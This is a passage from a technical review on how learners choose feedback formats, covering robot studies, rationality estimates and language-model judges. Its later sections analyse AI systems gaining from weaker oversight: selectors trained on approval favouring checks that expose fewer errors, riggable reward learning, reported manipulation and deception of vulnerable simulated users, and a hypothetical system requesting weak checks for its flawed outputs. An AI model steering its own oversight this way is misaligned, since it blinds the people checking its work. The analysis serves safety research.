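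Anand and colleagues motivate their method with the example of someone who will correct a household robot in detail near a fragile vase but only wants to give quick approvals during routine movements. Yet their fixed ψ gives each format the same probability and cost in every state. They say that the method could allow for differences between states, but that accurate probabilities for each one would be hard to obtain. Vijayanarasimhan and Grauman's program already varied the cost from image to image, although it did not account for missing answers.

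### When to stop

The robot stops when it runs out of budget or when the divergence between the feedback and the retrained classifier falls below a threshold, δ. The designer can set a lower threshold for tasks where mistakes are more dangerous.

This stopping rule checks whether the classifier agrees with the labels the robot derived from the answers, so it cannot detect the false labels that rankings and demonstrations sometimes produce. It can also miss errors in the classifier because it compares only the shares of each label. Suppose the feedback labels the first of four actions as severe and the other three as harmless, while the classifier labels the second as severe and the rest as harmless. The shares match, so the divergence is zero. The rule then gives the robot no reason to ask more about that state, although the classifier has mislabelled two actions and treats the severe one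 as harmless.

In the simulations, robots that stopped by this rule used fewer queries than robots that spent a budget of 400, and their penalties were comparable.

### Simulated grass, vases and boxes

Anand and colleagues tested the method on three simulated tasks. In the first, a robot crosses a city where driving over grass does mild damage, or severe damage if the grass has a puddle. In the second, it moves through a room of vases, and breaking one is worse on a hard floor than on carpet. In the third, it pushes a box past hazard zones and can avoid harm by wrapping the box first.

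The researchers compared adaptive feedback selection with four other ways of choosing questions. One always used the format that took the least human effort, and another always used the one the person was most likely to answer in. A third, called reward inference, chose the most informative format, taking into account how reliably the person answers in it. The fourth used adaptive feedback selection but picked states at random. Across the three tasks, adaptive feedback selection had penalties similar to or lower than those of the alternatives.

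Avoiding side effects made the robot take longer routes. The table gives the average cost of completing each task with a query budget of 400, as reported by Anand and colleagues, where lower is better:

| Robot | City | Vases | Box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores side effects | 36.1 | 36.0 | 39.8 |
| Reward inference | 40.1 | 37.4 | 42.2 |
| Adaptive feedback selection | 64.8 | 52.7 | 48.3 |
| Knows all side effects in advance | 51.4 | 54.5 | 44.6 |

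The researchers concluded that their method did not substantially affect task performance. That is reasonable for the box task, but in the city the method's cost was 79 per cent higher than that of the robot that ignored side effects and 26 per cent higher than that of the robot that knew them all in advance. The second gap shows that part of the detour was unnecessary. One possible cause is the rule that labels many unproven actions as severe, which would make the robot avoid safe routes.

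In their 2024 version, Anand and Saisubramanian also tested single formats and pairs. Corrections reduced side effects with less feedback than the other single formats, although they required constant supervision. Approvals and rankings worked much better when combined with corrections. Demonstrations worked better before corrections in the box task but after them in the vase task. This is a good argument for a selector, because a designer would have struggled to predict the right order for each task.

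### Thirty people and a robot arm

For the main test with people, Anand and colleagues recruited 30 participants aged 18 to 72. A robot arm had to deliver a plush toy and a rigid white box to separate bins without hitting the objects in between. Hitting a fragile object was a mild side effect when the arm carried the toy and a severe one when it carried the box. Hitting a sturdy object was harmless with the toy and mild with the box.

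Participants first practised four formats: approval, correction, ranking and demonstration. For approvals and rankings, they watched simulated movements on a screen and clicked an answer. For corrections and demonstrations, they moved the real arm by hand. After four practice questions in each format, they rated how likely they were to answer such a question and how much effort it took. These ratings set the robot's values of ψ and C. Each participant then trained the robot under four methods, in varying orders.

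| Method | Average penalty | Workload (1–7) | Perceived competence (1–9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive feedback selection | 3.83 | 2.34 | 7.04 |
| Reward inference | 5.00 | 2.64 | 6.68 |
| Selected states, demonstrations only | 10.50 | 2.56 | 5.88 |
| Random states, adaptive formats | 11.55 | 2.26 | 5.88 |

The full method had the lowest average penalty, but its lead over reward inference is uncertain because the difference, 1.17 points, was smaller than the standard error of the full method's average, 1.21. Reward inference had a standard error of zero, so it incurred the same penalty with every participant, 5 points, which equals one mild side effect. The researchers reported no significance test for the penalties.

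The other two gaps are much larger. Choosing formats adaptively did not help when the robot asked about random states, which suggests that where the robot asked mattered at least as much as how. The adaptive method did better than demonstrations alone, but demonstrations were a weak single format to compare against, since corrections had done better in the 2024 simulations. The study did not include a robot that asked only for corrections in the selected states, so it cannot show whether switching between formats was better than using the best one throughout.

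Participants rated the full method as significantly more competent than the last two, and about as competent as reward inference. The only significant difference in workload was between the version with random states and reward inference. The full method was slightly more work than the version with random states and less work than the other two. The researchers nevertheless concluded that it reduced workload compared with the other methods.

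Participants also rated how well the robot's choices matched their own views, on a scale from 1 to 7 with a midpoint of 4. The full method averaged 3.79 for its choice of formats and 3.14 for its choice of states. The researchers described the questions as well aligned with participants' preferences, but both averages were below the midpoint, even though the robot had each person's stated costs and probabilities. The ratings did not differ significantly between methods.

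### How much more a demonstration should cost

After the practice, participants rated the workload of each format on a seven-point scale. Approval averaged 2.11 and demonstration 2.62. This was the only significant difference between formats, although the researchers also describe corrections as taking substantial effort. The half-point gap is small compared with the differences in effort that other researchers have assumed or measured.

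| Basis for the price | Cost of a demonstration relative to an approval or label query | Share of the demonstration's information the cheaper query needs, gain ÷ cost |
|---|---|---|
| Workload ratings, Anand and colleagues | 1.2 | 81% |
| Points assigned by Bullard and colleagues | 2 | 50% |
| Costs assigned by Fitzgerald and colleagues | 4 | 25% |
| Answer times, Cakmak and Thomaz | 7.3 | 14% |

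These figures measure different things. On the workload questionnaire, people rate how demanding an activity feels, so a task can take much longer without getting a much higher rating. The scale also starts at 1 rather than zero, so the ratio is only a rough guide. The demonstrations differed too, since Anand and colleagues' participants moved the arm to one safe position while Cakmak and Thomaz's showed a whole skill.

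A designer who borrows an effort value from another study may therefore change the robot's behaviour a great deal. If an approval query carried 30 per cent of a demonstration's information, the robot would choose it over the demonstration with the values in the last two rows of the table, but not with those in the first two.

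## When the learner misjudges what a format is worth

A learner can choose the wrong format because its effort value is wrong or because it misjudges how much an answer will teach it. It calculates expected information gain from its own model of the person. If that model overestimates how informative demonstrations are, the learner will request too many of them, even if nothing rewards it for doing so.

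### An overrated demonstration

Suppose the pouring robot has two equally likely candidate reward functions left, and every answer points to one of them. According to its model, a demonstration points to the right one 90 per cent of the time and a comparison 80 per cent of the time. The expected information gain is one bit minus the entropy of a coin with that bias. This is 0.53 bits for a demonstration and 0.28 bits for a comparison, so the robot requests a demonstration.

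But the arm is awkward to move, and this person's demonstrations point to the right candidate only 65 per cent of the time. Each demonstration therefore provides 0.07 bits, about a quarter of what the comparison would have provided.

The robot also puts too much confidence in the answer. After one demonstration, it gives the indicated candidate a probability of 0.90, when the correct figure is 0.65. If it collects three demonstrations and goes with the majority, it calculates that it will be right 97 per cent of the time, but it is actually right 72 per cent of the time. With three comparisons instead, it would be right 90 per cent of the time.

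This robot would do better to ignore the first demonstration. If the demonstration points the right way, the probability the robot assigns to the true candidate rises from 0.5 to 0.9, a gain of 0.85 bits. If it points the wrong way, the probability falls to 0.1, a loss of 2.32 bits. Since it points the wrong way 35 per cent of the time, the robot loses 0.26 bits on average. The table gives the average gain or loss for other combinations.

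| Actual reliability of the demonstration | Robot assumes 65% | Robot assumes 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | +0.07 bits | −0.26 bits |
| 90% | +0.29 bits | +0.53 bits |

A robot that underestimates how reliable feedback is wastes information but still moves toward the truth on average. It can also choose the wrong format. If it assumed demonstrations were 65 per cent reliable when they were actually 90 per cent reliable, it would ask for comparisons even though demonstrations were the better format.

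Contradictory answers could reveal the mistake. The robot predicts that two demonstrations will agree 82 per cent of the time, but this person's agree only 55 per cent of the time. A program cannot learn from that gap if its designer has fixed the reliability in advance.

### Estimating β for each format

In the Boltzmann model, β represents reliability. When two options differ by one point of reward, reliabilities of 65, 80 and 90 per cent correspond to β values of about 0.6, 1.4 and 2.2. Many designers use one β value for every format, as Fitzgerald and colleagues did for INQUIRE.

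Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, tested the alternative of estimating β separately for each format. They used calibration questions, in which the person answers according to a reward function the learner already knows. The only unknown is how reliably the person answers, so the learner can choose the β that makes those answers most likely.

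Most of the tests used simulated people in a grid of 100 squares, where the reward for each step depended on the colour of the square. For each of three formats (demonstrations, comparisons and emergency stops), the learner received five calibration answers for each of four known reward functions. It then received five answers about an unknown one. Its estimates of β were off by only 0.05 to 0.06 on average. When people answered much less reliably than the default β of 1 implied, the learner that used estimated values did significantly better than one that used the default, and about as well as one that knew the true β.

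Overestimating β did more damage than underestimating it, and Ghosal and colleagues proved three results that help explain why. If the person never makes a mistake, the true reward function remains one of the best explanations of the answers, whatever β the learner assumes. The learner becomes more confident as the assumed β rises. If the person picks a worse option, the likelihood of the true reward function shrinks exponentially as the assumed β rises. They therefore recommend erring on the low side. In their tests, a β that was too low hardly affected the resulting behaviour, although it made the estimated reward values less accurate.

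They also found that the most informative format depends on β even when the person is equally reliable in every format. Demonstrations gave the most information when β was high, and comparisons did when it was low. A demonstrator who acts almost at random has many movements to pick from, and most may reveal little about what the learner needs to know. In a comparison, the learner can offer two movements whose difference matters. The usual order, demonstrations and then comparisons, can therefore be wrong for someone who finds demonstrating hard.

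A learner that chooses formats uses β both to choose the query and to interpret the answer, so a wrong β affects both steps. Ghosal and colleagues separated these effects by correcting β for one step at a time.

| | True β, demonstrations | True β, comparisons | True β, stops | Default β | Step where the correct β mattered more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First test | 0.1 | 10 | 1 | 1 | Choosing the query |
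| Second test | 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 10 | Interpreting the answer |

In the first test, the default greatly overrated demonstrations and underrated comparisons, so the learner asked for comparisons only with the correct values. In the second, the learner mostly asked for demonstrations even with the default, and its main problem was trusting the demonstrations far too much.

Seven people aged 21 to 58 then took part in a study. Each gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five reward functions, which they could see on the screen. The researchers deliberately made the demonstrations hard by having the marker move six times a second and keep sliding in its last direction if the person did not press a key. The learner estimated β from four of the reward functions and then tried to infer the fifth.

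Estimating β significantly improved learning from demonstrations (p = 0.02) but made no detectable difference with comparisons (p = 0.34), which people answered almost perfectly. The benefit was particularly large when the learner chose between the two formats (p = 0.0001). This is direct evidence that a separate β for each format helps a learner that chooses its format, but the 35 trials came from only seven people, who used an interface built to make the formats differ.

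A single number such as β also cannot describe every kind of mistake. Ghosal and colleagues simulated people who cared too little about later rewards, people who judged a whole movement by its most intense moment, and people who were too optimistic or pessimistic about what would happen next. When these people gave demonstrations, estimating β helped with the first two biases but not the third. For simulated people with both of the first two biases, estimating β instead of using the default reduced regret from 0.37 to 0.11, on a scale where zero is the best possible behaviour and one is random. A learner with an exact model of both biases reached 0.05.

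Some biases affect only certain formats. Someone who misjudges how a robot will move may give a poor demonstration, but can still compare two finished movements. A designer who knows about such a bias can have the learner favour the format it does not affect.

Calibration is difficult in practice. Ghosal and colleagues had to ask people to act on an assigned reward function, which they acknowledge may be hard outside a simple game. People may also answer more or less carefully when they are pretending to have a preference than when they actually have it. They suggest that a learner could instead estimate β while the reward function is still unknown, but they did not test this. In later simulations, Baur and colleagues gave comparisons and demonstrations separate rationality parameters, but they chose the values rather than measuring them in people.

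### Options the person never had

A learner with the right β can still misjudge a format if it is wrong about the choice set. If the person cannot push the pouring robot's arm down far enough for a low pour, a demonstration carries no information about which height they prefer. A robot that wrongly includes the low pour in the choice set expects a full bit of information from a demonstration, so it asks for one. It would have learned the preference by showing the person a high pour and a low pour and asking which is better.

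The learner has to guess which options a person could choose from when giving a demonstration, but not when making a comparison. If people can do less than it assumes, it will overrate demonstrations when selecting a format.

Freedman and colleagues tried 24 combinations for each type of mismatch in their tests with random choice sets. The losses in the table are relative to a robot that knew the person's real options. A negative loss means the mistake happened to help.

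| Robot's assumed options, compared with the person's real ones | Where the best option is | Mean loss of reward |
|---|---|---|
| Some missing | In both sets | 0.04 |
| Some extra | In both sets | −0.04 |
| Some missing and some extra | In both sets | −0.001 |
| Some extra | Only in the robot's set | 0.228 |
| Some missing and some extra | Only in the robot's set | 2.059 |

The mean in the last row is high because of a few disastrous cases, the worst of which had a loss of 24.7. In those cases, the person's choice was the worst option in the robot's set, so the robot inferred the opposite of what they wanted. This cannot happen if the robot's set includes all the person's real options and the person had a choice, because the set then contains at least one option worse than the one they picked.

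Freedman and colleagues therefore suggest assuming a larger choice set when in doubt. Their evidence is limited to these random sets in small grid worlds, and assuming a larger set may make format selection worse. In the pouring example, the robot overrated the demonstration because it assumed too many options. They also suggest that the robot check its choice set with the person, which would help here. If the robot asked, "Could you have poured from lower down?", the answer would show that its estimate was wrong.

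Mehta and Losey (2022) describe a similar case in *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction*. Someone who cannot reach across a table will always stop short when demonstrating, but can still compare two movements that go all the way across. Mehta and Losey propose using several formats together to find out which is biased, and leave this to future work.

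### A missing feature

The person may also care about something that none of the learner's candidate reward functions includes, and then no choice of weights will be right. *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying* (2025) calls such a model misspecified, meaning that no setting of its parameters can reproduce the real process, and explains that applying Bayes' rule can then produce unreliable or biased beliefs.

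Mehta and Losey measured the effect with 500 simulated people who taught a robot arm. The people differed in how much they cared about the arm's distance from a bowl, its distance from a ball and its height above a table. The robot received one demonstration and then asked ten comparison questions. It used DemPref, a system by Bıyık and colleagues that infers a weight for each feature in a fixed list.

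DemPref learned well with all three features on the list, but with one missing, its behaviour got worse as it received more comparisons. If someone picks a movement because it stays away from the ball, a robot with no feature for the ball has to attribute the choice to the bowl or the table, and each further answer adds to the error.

The robot still rates the comparisons as valuable because it calculates their value using only the candidates on its list. It may also become more confident as its behaviour gets worse, so a learner that scores its own progress may not detect the decline. Mehta and Losey did not let the robot choose the format, but a selector using the same candidates would have the same problem.

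*On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (2024) reports a related result from simulations in which people's moral judgements did not fit the form the learner assumed. As the mismatch grew, carefully chosen questions performed worse relative to random ones.

Calibration questions may not reveal a missing feature. If the designer builds the known reward functions from the same incomplete list of features, the person may answer every calibration question correctly. The learner would then set a high β and give even more weight to later answers that it will misinterpret.

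Mehta and Losey's remedy is to drop the list of features and train three neural networks to predict reward directly from the robot's situation. Each network learns to score the person's demonstration or correction above slightly altered versions of it, and to score the preferred movement higher in a comparison. This method did better than DemPref when DemPref's list was missing a feature, but worse when the list was complete.

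The same trade-off appeared with demonstrations and corrections in a test with ten simulated people and three tasks. A rival method, FERL, can learn missing features from extra demonstrations. When one feature was missing, the networks had lower regret than FERL on all three tasks, even though FERL received ten extra demonstrations that did not count toward its total. The networks matched FERL on one task and did worse on the other two when every feature was known.

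A designer could also keep the list and add one more candidate, "something else matters", under which either answer to a comparison is equally likely. Suppose this candidate starts with a probability of 10 per cent, while two ordinary candidates start at 45 per cent each and predict opposite answers with 90 per cent reliability. If the person's first six answers split evenly, the probability of "something else" rises to about 70 per cent. The robot could then stop asking for comparisons and ask an open question instead. A careless person could produce the same split, so it would show only that the comparisons were not working. If the missing feature happens to line up with a listed one, the answers may look consistent, and the extra candidate won't help.

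### When the format changes the verdict

So far, we have assumed that the person has one fixed set of preferences, which some formats reveal more clearly than others. Research on language models suggests that the format can also change which response is preferred.

Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, collected two kinds of feedback on the same responses. In one, annotators rated each response from 1 to 7. In the other, they picked the better of two responses or called them equal. When the researchers converted the ratings into comparisons, these disagreed with the direct comparisons on 59 per cent of 500 pairs judged by people and on 58 per cent of 42,000 pairs judged by GPT-3.5-Turbo, an early ChatGPT model.

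In most of the disagreements between ratings and comparisons, one format gave "equal" and the other gave a winner. The two formats gave opposite winners for 14 per cent of the pairs judged by people and 9 per cent of those judged by the model. Some of the mismatch is probably ordinary disagreement between annotators. Bansal and colleagues found that people agreed with one another on comparisons 62.7 per cent of the time, with half credit when only one side said "equal". By the same rule, people's ratings and comparisons agree about 63 per cent of the time.

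Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on ratings and another on comparisons, then used each to pick the best of 64 responses. When people judged the chosen responses by comparison, the model trained on comparisons raised the win rate against a reference model by 11.2 percentage points, and the one trained on ratings raised it by 5.3. When people judged by rating, the gains were 4.3 points for the model trained on comparisons and 5 for the one trained on ratings. A designer who tests a learner in only one format may therefore favour whichever training format matches the test.

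Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, looked for a cause by testing language models that act as judges. They rewrote the response a judge had liked less to be more assertive, wordier or more flattering. The judge then switched to the altered response in about 35 per cent of cases when it compared the two, but in only 9 per cent when it scored each separately. In another test, a program could check that every response followed its formatting instructions equally well. The judges gave the responses identical scores 85 to 93 per cent of the time, but declared a tie in only 2 to 7 per cent of comparisons.

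A selector that counts bits would probably choose the comparisons, since they nearly always produce a winner. But in this test the winner depended on style, and the learner would have treated it as evidence about quality.

Scoring responses separately has its own weakness, because many of them get the same score. Gondara, Novikova and colleagues (2026), in *The Format is the Filter*, had three judge models assess 15,406 responses in five formats. With a yes-or-no verdict, the top score was tied for 77 to 78 per cent of prompts, so a program looking for the best response usually had to pick at random among the tied ones. Scores on a scale from 0 to 100 carried about 2.8 to 3.6 bits of information, equivalent to 7 to 12 equally used levels, compared with 6.7 bits if the judges had used all 101 scores equally. A selector that valued the scale at 6.7 bits would greatly overestimate how much information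 it provides.

These differences may matter less after training. Gondara and colleagues used the judgements to select training data for 66 models. They got better results with selected data than with random data, but could not detect that any format was better than another.

### Models that give the feedback

Even two versions of the same question can produce different answers. In *DelegationBench*, Pochampally (2026) tested ten models on whether an AI agent should take an action or check with the user first. In one scenario, the user asks the agent to clean up generated files, and the agent proposes either to move a thumbnail to the Trash or to delete it permanently. The model can choose to act, ask permission, request a missing fact or refuse.

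Each model judged 48 scenarios in five versions: the original menu, the same menu with the options reordered, a concise menu, a menu worded as a policy, and an open question. The largest change in how often a model chose to act ranged from 4.2 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.8 to 52.5 for GPT-OSS-20B. For eight of the ten models, the policy wording caused the largest change. That version is still a menu, so a learner can get different answers by rewording its request, even if it asks for the same kind of answer.

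All ten models also asked permission less often when carrying out tasks than when judging proposed actions. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite chose to ask in 47.5 per cent of its judgements, but stopped to ask the user in only 4.2 per cent of cases when it did the tasks itself with software tools. Judging resembles answering an approval query and acting resembles giving a demonstration, so a learner could draw opposite conclusions from the two about how cautious an agent should be. The acting setting also hid the proposed action and left out any mention of permission, so Pochampally could not tell which change caused the difference.

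Developers increasingly use language models in place of human annotators. A β for each format allows for random mistakes, which tend to cancel out over many answers. But a model judge that consistently favours assertive responses repeats the same mistake, so more answers only make the learner more certain of the wrong conclusion. Because consistency is a poor sign of reliability, the learner needs calibration questions whose correct answers it knows from another source, such as whether a response follows formatting rules, which Tripathi and colleagues could check with a program.

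Models are easier to calibrate than people because a developer can ask the same question thousands of times and in every order. In *DelegationBench*, varying the order of the options brought all ten models' answers closer to the votes of three human annotators, although the improvement was close to zero for Gemini 3.6 Flash. Developers have to calibrate separately for each judge and each format. Gondara and colleagues found that judges comparing responses favoured those in a particular position, but the position differed between judges. The rating scale also matters. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026), changing only the scale moved toxicity ratings by up to 15.5 per cent of its range.

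Clear rules also help. When Pochampally gave three of the models a written policy that settled each case, their accuracy was between 97.3 and 100 per cent, averaged over cases where they should act and cases where they should ask. A developer who can write down the criterion should therefore include it in the question, though this is harder when the learner is asking for feedback because nobody has been able to write it down.

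## When the learner gains from being checked less

A learner may ask for weak feedback by mistake, because it misjudges the formats, but it could also have a reason to. If its reward is the person's approval, a check that finds fewer errors will bring more reward. Two results about Bayesian learners suggest that a learner should never prefer the weaker check, though both depend on conditions that a real system may not meet.

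### Why a Bayesian learner should want the stronger check

The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that someone who maximises expected reward never expects to lose by getting free information before making a decision. Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, sets out the proof. Let U(a, r) be the value of action a if the true reward function is r. Acting now is worth:

max_a Σ_r P(r) · U(a, r)

Acting after an answer c is worth, on average:

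Σ_c P(c) · max_a Σ_r P(r | c) · U(a, r)

The learner can expect to do at least as well with an answer as without one, because it could always ignore the answer and do what it would have done anyway. It can expect to do better if at least one possible answer would change which action is best.

Neth's *Rational Aversion to Information* illustrates the theorem with bets on a horse race, and the same payoffs work for the pouring robot. Suppose the person is equally likely to want a low pour or a high one. The right pour scores 1 point, the wrong one loses 2, and doing nothing scores 0. Without more information, either pour has an expected score of −0.5, so the robot does nothing. An answer that is right 75 per cent of the time raises the expected score to 0.25, and one that is right 90 per cent of the time raises it to 0.7. An answer that is right only 60 per cent of the time neither helps nor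 harms, because the robot would still do nothing.

The theorem also applies to a choice between two checks if the weaker one is equivalent to the stronger one with random errors added. The stronger check then provides all the information the weaker one does, so switching to it cannot lower the expected score.

The other result is that, before an answer arrives, the average of all the beliefs the learner might end up with equals the belief it has now. Salow uses this in *The Externalist's Guide to Fishing for Compliments* to argue that nobody can knowingly bias an inquiry toward the conclusion they would like. For example, jurors who know that the prosecution will present only incriminating facts already expect a one-sided case, so they should become more confident of guilt only if the case is stronger than they expected.

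An invented example shows how this applies to feedback formats. Suppose 30 per cent of a system's outputs hide an error. Asking a person to compare an output with another one exposes 10 per cent of these errors, while asking for a critique exposes 60 per cent. The system starts out 70 per cent confident that an output is sound. A comparison exposes nothing 97 per cent of the time, which raises the system's confidence to 72 per cent. A critique exposes nothing 82 per cent of the time, which raises it to 85 per cent. When either check exposes an error, confidence falls to zero. A comparison therefore raises confidence more often than a critique does, but by less, and the average is still 70 per cent with either format.

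### Where the two results fail

Good's theorem assumes that obtaining the information uses no resources. A learner that is penalized for using human effort may therefore choose comparisons even if it isn't rewarded for avoiding errors.

It also assumes that checking doesn't change the situation. Skyrms gives the example of a film in which Costello has to keep a match dry. Costello lights it to make sure it is dry, so he has no match when he needs one.

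A further assumption is that the learner is certain it will update correctly. Neth argues that people have good reasons to doubt this about themselves, and that the doubt can make it rational to refuse free information. With the payoffs above, for example, the robot that took demonstrations to be 90 per cent reliable when the true figure was 65 would pour after a demonstration and score −0.05 on average, slightly worse than doing nothing.

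The robot would not detect the problem, because it relies on its own estimate of how reliable the demonstrations are. A separate program that chose the format and had an accurate estimate would do better to refuse the demonstration, even if it were free. Neth notes that Good's argument does not apply to decisions about what someone else should learn. A system may have this structure if one program selects the questions and another learns from the answers.

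The result about average beliefs fails if the learner ignores which check it used. In the invented example, suppose the system treats a clean comparison as a clean critique. Its confidence then rises to 85 per cent in 97 per cent of cases, so its average confidence rises from 70 to 83 per cent although the outputs are no better.

Even a learner that updates perfectly can gain from a weak check if its reward depends on reaching a certain level of confidence. Salow points out that someone can keep inquiring until the evidence is strong enough and then stop. This makes the desired result more likely without changing the average belief.

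Suppose the invented system may release an output once it is 80 per cent confident that the output is sound. A single critique makes it that confident 82 per cent of the time. Comparisons raise its confidence in smaller steps. If each comparison has an independent 10 per cent chance of exposing a hidden error, the system needs six clean comparisons in a row, which it gets 86 per cent of the time. Using comparisons therefore lets it release about four more outputs in every hundred, all of which contain errors.

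### When approval is the reward

So far, the learner has used feedback to find out what the person wants, and its reward has come from acting on what it learned. If developers train it on approval instead, the person's feedback is also its reward. Suppose that in the invented example the person approves every output unless the check exposes an error.

| Per 100 outputs | Comparisons | Critiques |
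|---|---|---|
| Errors exposed | 3 | 18 |
| Outputs approved | 97 | 82 |
| Approved outputs that contain an error | 27 | 12 |
| Information about whether each output is sound | 0.05 bits | 0.39 bits |

A selector that maximises information gain will choose critiques, which provide about seven times as much information as comparisons. A selector trained on approval will instead choose comparisons, although they find one sixth as many errors. This can happen without any plan to deceive. The selector tries both formats, gets more approval after comparisons, and training then makes it ask for comparisons more often.

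Critiques could raise approval later, because the system could learn from the errors they expose, but the gain would be limited. Approval under critiques would reach 97 per cent only after the error rate had fallen from 30 to 5 per cent, and switching to comparisons at that point would raise it to 99.5 per cent. A selector that maximises approval on the next verdict alone would never request a critique, but one that maximises approval over many verdicts might therefore use critiques while the system still has a lot to learn and comparisons afterwards.

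### Choosing whom to ask

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies learners that pursue a reward function while still learning it. Its main example is a child who asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and treats the first answer as final. A child who has learned to want to be a banker gets 10 points for becoming one, while a child who has learned to want to be a doctor gets only 1 point for becoming one. The child therefore scores more if the parent answers "banker".

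Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process *uninfluenceable* if the right reward function depends only on facts about the world, and the learner's actions merely help it discover those facts. In symbols, with μ for a possible world and h for everything the learner has done and observed:

P(R | h) = Σ_μ P(R | μ) · P(μ | h)

A process is *unriggable* if the learner's behaviour cannot change the average reward function it will end up with, and *riggable* otherwise. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but an unriggable process can still be influenceable. What the child knows about the parents determines which kind of process it is.

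| What the child knows in advance | What the choice of parent changes | Kind of process |
|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, but the child does not know on which career | Nothing | Uninfluenceable |
| Each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other | The career, if the parents disagree, but not the average | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | The career, every time | Riggable |

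In the last case, the child chooses a career by choosing which parent to ask. Armstrong and colleagues add a penalty of 1 point for asking the mother, whichever career is right. The child still asks her, because doing so earns 9 points and asking the father earns only 1, even though the penalty makes this choice worse under both reward functions. An unriggable process never leads a learner to accept such a certain loss. Armstrong and colleagues prove that any riggable process can, if its reward functions are suitably relabeled.

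A learner can still gain by influencing an unriggable process. Suppose a coin flip decides which colour a learner plays at chess, and it is rewarded if that colour wins. Before the flip, it can swap the two goals, so that it is rewarded if the other colour wins. Each goal is still equally likely, so the process is unriggable. But the learner will swap them, because losing on purpose is easier than winning.

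Armstrong and colleagues also trained simulated learners on a small grid with a father, a mother, some money and a stethoscope. Each move carried a penalty of 0.1 points. They treated the mother's answer as correct and compared a standard learner with a *counterfactual* learner, whose goal was whatever the mother would have said if asked.

| What the parents would say | What the standard learner did | Its score by its own measure | Its score by the mother's answer | Counterfactual learner's score |
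|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Asked the mother, then took the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Asked nobody and took the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Either answer from each parent, with equal probability | Asked the father, who was nearer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |

The second row is the clearest case of a learner avoiding feedback. The learner could already predict that both parents would say "doctor". But until it asked, its reward was an even mixture of the two careers, so the money was worth 5 points, and asking would have made it worthless. In the third row, the learner saved 0.2 points by asking the nearer parent but lost more than half of what the counterfactual learner scored.

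The same distinctions apply to feedback formats. If every format gives noisy evidence about one fixed set of preferences, and the learner models the noise correctly, choosing a format is like choosing which parent to ask when both would give the same answer. The choice becomes riggable if the formats predictably lead to different reward functions and the learner accepts whichever one it gets. This could happen with language models, because Bansal and colleagues found that ratings and comparisons sometimes give opposite winners. A learner that could predict these reversals could influence its own goal through its choice of format.

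### Tracing the incentive in a diagram

Designers can look for this kind of problem before they train anything. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) analyses a decision by drawing a causal influence diagram, in which arrows run from the learner's decision, through the things it affects, to its reward. The diagram can show which facts would be useful for the learner to know and where the learner has an *instrumental control incentive*, meaning that it can influence its reward through some variable.

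The test for a control incentive is simple. Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020), in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, prove that a diagram with one decision allows a control incentive on a variable only if a path of arrows leads from the decision through that variable to the reward. For the selector trained on approval, the path is:

format → errors exposed → approval → reward

The selector may therefore have an incentive to control how many errors the person sees. The diagram shows only that this incentive is possible. If comparisons and critiques revealed the same number of errors, the path would still be in the diagram, but the selector would gain nothing by choosing one over the other.

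Carey and colleagues apply the test to a program that selects social media posts and gets its reward from clicks. Posts influence users' opinions, and opinions influence clicks, so the program may gain by changing what users think. They propose rewarding it instead for the clicks that a model predicts from users' original opinions. Posts still influence opinions, but the program no longer gains from this.

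*The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) distinguishes intention, which concerns the reasons an agent chose its policy, from a control incentive, which concerns whether the best policies would benefit from controlling a variable. A selector that increasingly asks for comparisons could therefore have this incentive without intending to hide anything, and a developer who finds the path in a diagram still has to check what the trained system does.

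### Incentives that training can hide or reveal

A learner may also fail to act on an incentive that exists. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, call an incentive *present* if some behaviour would improve the learner's score. It is *hidden* if the learner would not learn that behaviour even with unlimited training, and *revealed* if it would. A learner *pursues* the incentive if it behaves that way.

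The researchers built a game to find out what reveals an incentive. In it, a learner plays against its own previous move. Defecting earns half a point more than cooperating in the current round but lowers the next round's score by a full point. They trained the learner to count only the current round, so it should always defect. It nearly always did so with ordinary training.

They then added an outer loop, called population-based training, which runs many learners at once and regularly replaces the lowest-scoring fifth with copies of the highest-scoring fifth. No individual learner had any reason to plan for the next round, but those that happened to cooperate created better conditions for themselves, so they scored higher and were copied. With large populations, the learners often cooperated. The outer loop had revealed the incentive without any change to the reward. Q-learning, an ordinary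 method, also failed the test in three of five runs, because it explored only occasionally and so its cooperative moves tended to follow other cooperative moves.

In a simulated news service, the outer loop made recommendations more accurate but also made users' interests change faster and further. The extra change in interests appeared only with learners more than 60 per cent accurate, so an incentive can have no visible effect in weak systems and emerge as they improve.

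As a remedy, the researchers moved the learners between copies of the environment so that no learner could benefit from its own earlier actions. This greatly reduced cooperation in the game, although cooperation still reached 20 per cent in some runs with small populations. The remedy did not work well in the news service.

Format selectors could have a similar outer loop. Suppose a developer trains ten selectors to maximise information gain and releases the one whose users are most satisfied. The developer has then selected for user satisfaction, even though none of the ten was trained on it. If one selector happened to ask for fewer critiques and its users saw fewer errors as a result, it would have an advantage.

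### What trained systems have done

Language models trained on people's approval do learn to exploit it. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained models with reinforcement learning on feedback from simulated users. The models reliably learned extreme forms of manipulation and deception. Even when only 2 per cent of users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify and target those users while behaving appropriately with everyone else.

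A format selector could be just as hard to catch if it learned to request weak checks for its flawed outputs. Suppose the invented system can tell which of its outputs contain a hidden error, and it requests comparisons for those and critiques for the sound ones. People would then write critiques for 70 per cent of the outputs, which looks like thorough checking, but the approval rate would still be 97 per cent and people would find only 3 errors per hundred outputs.

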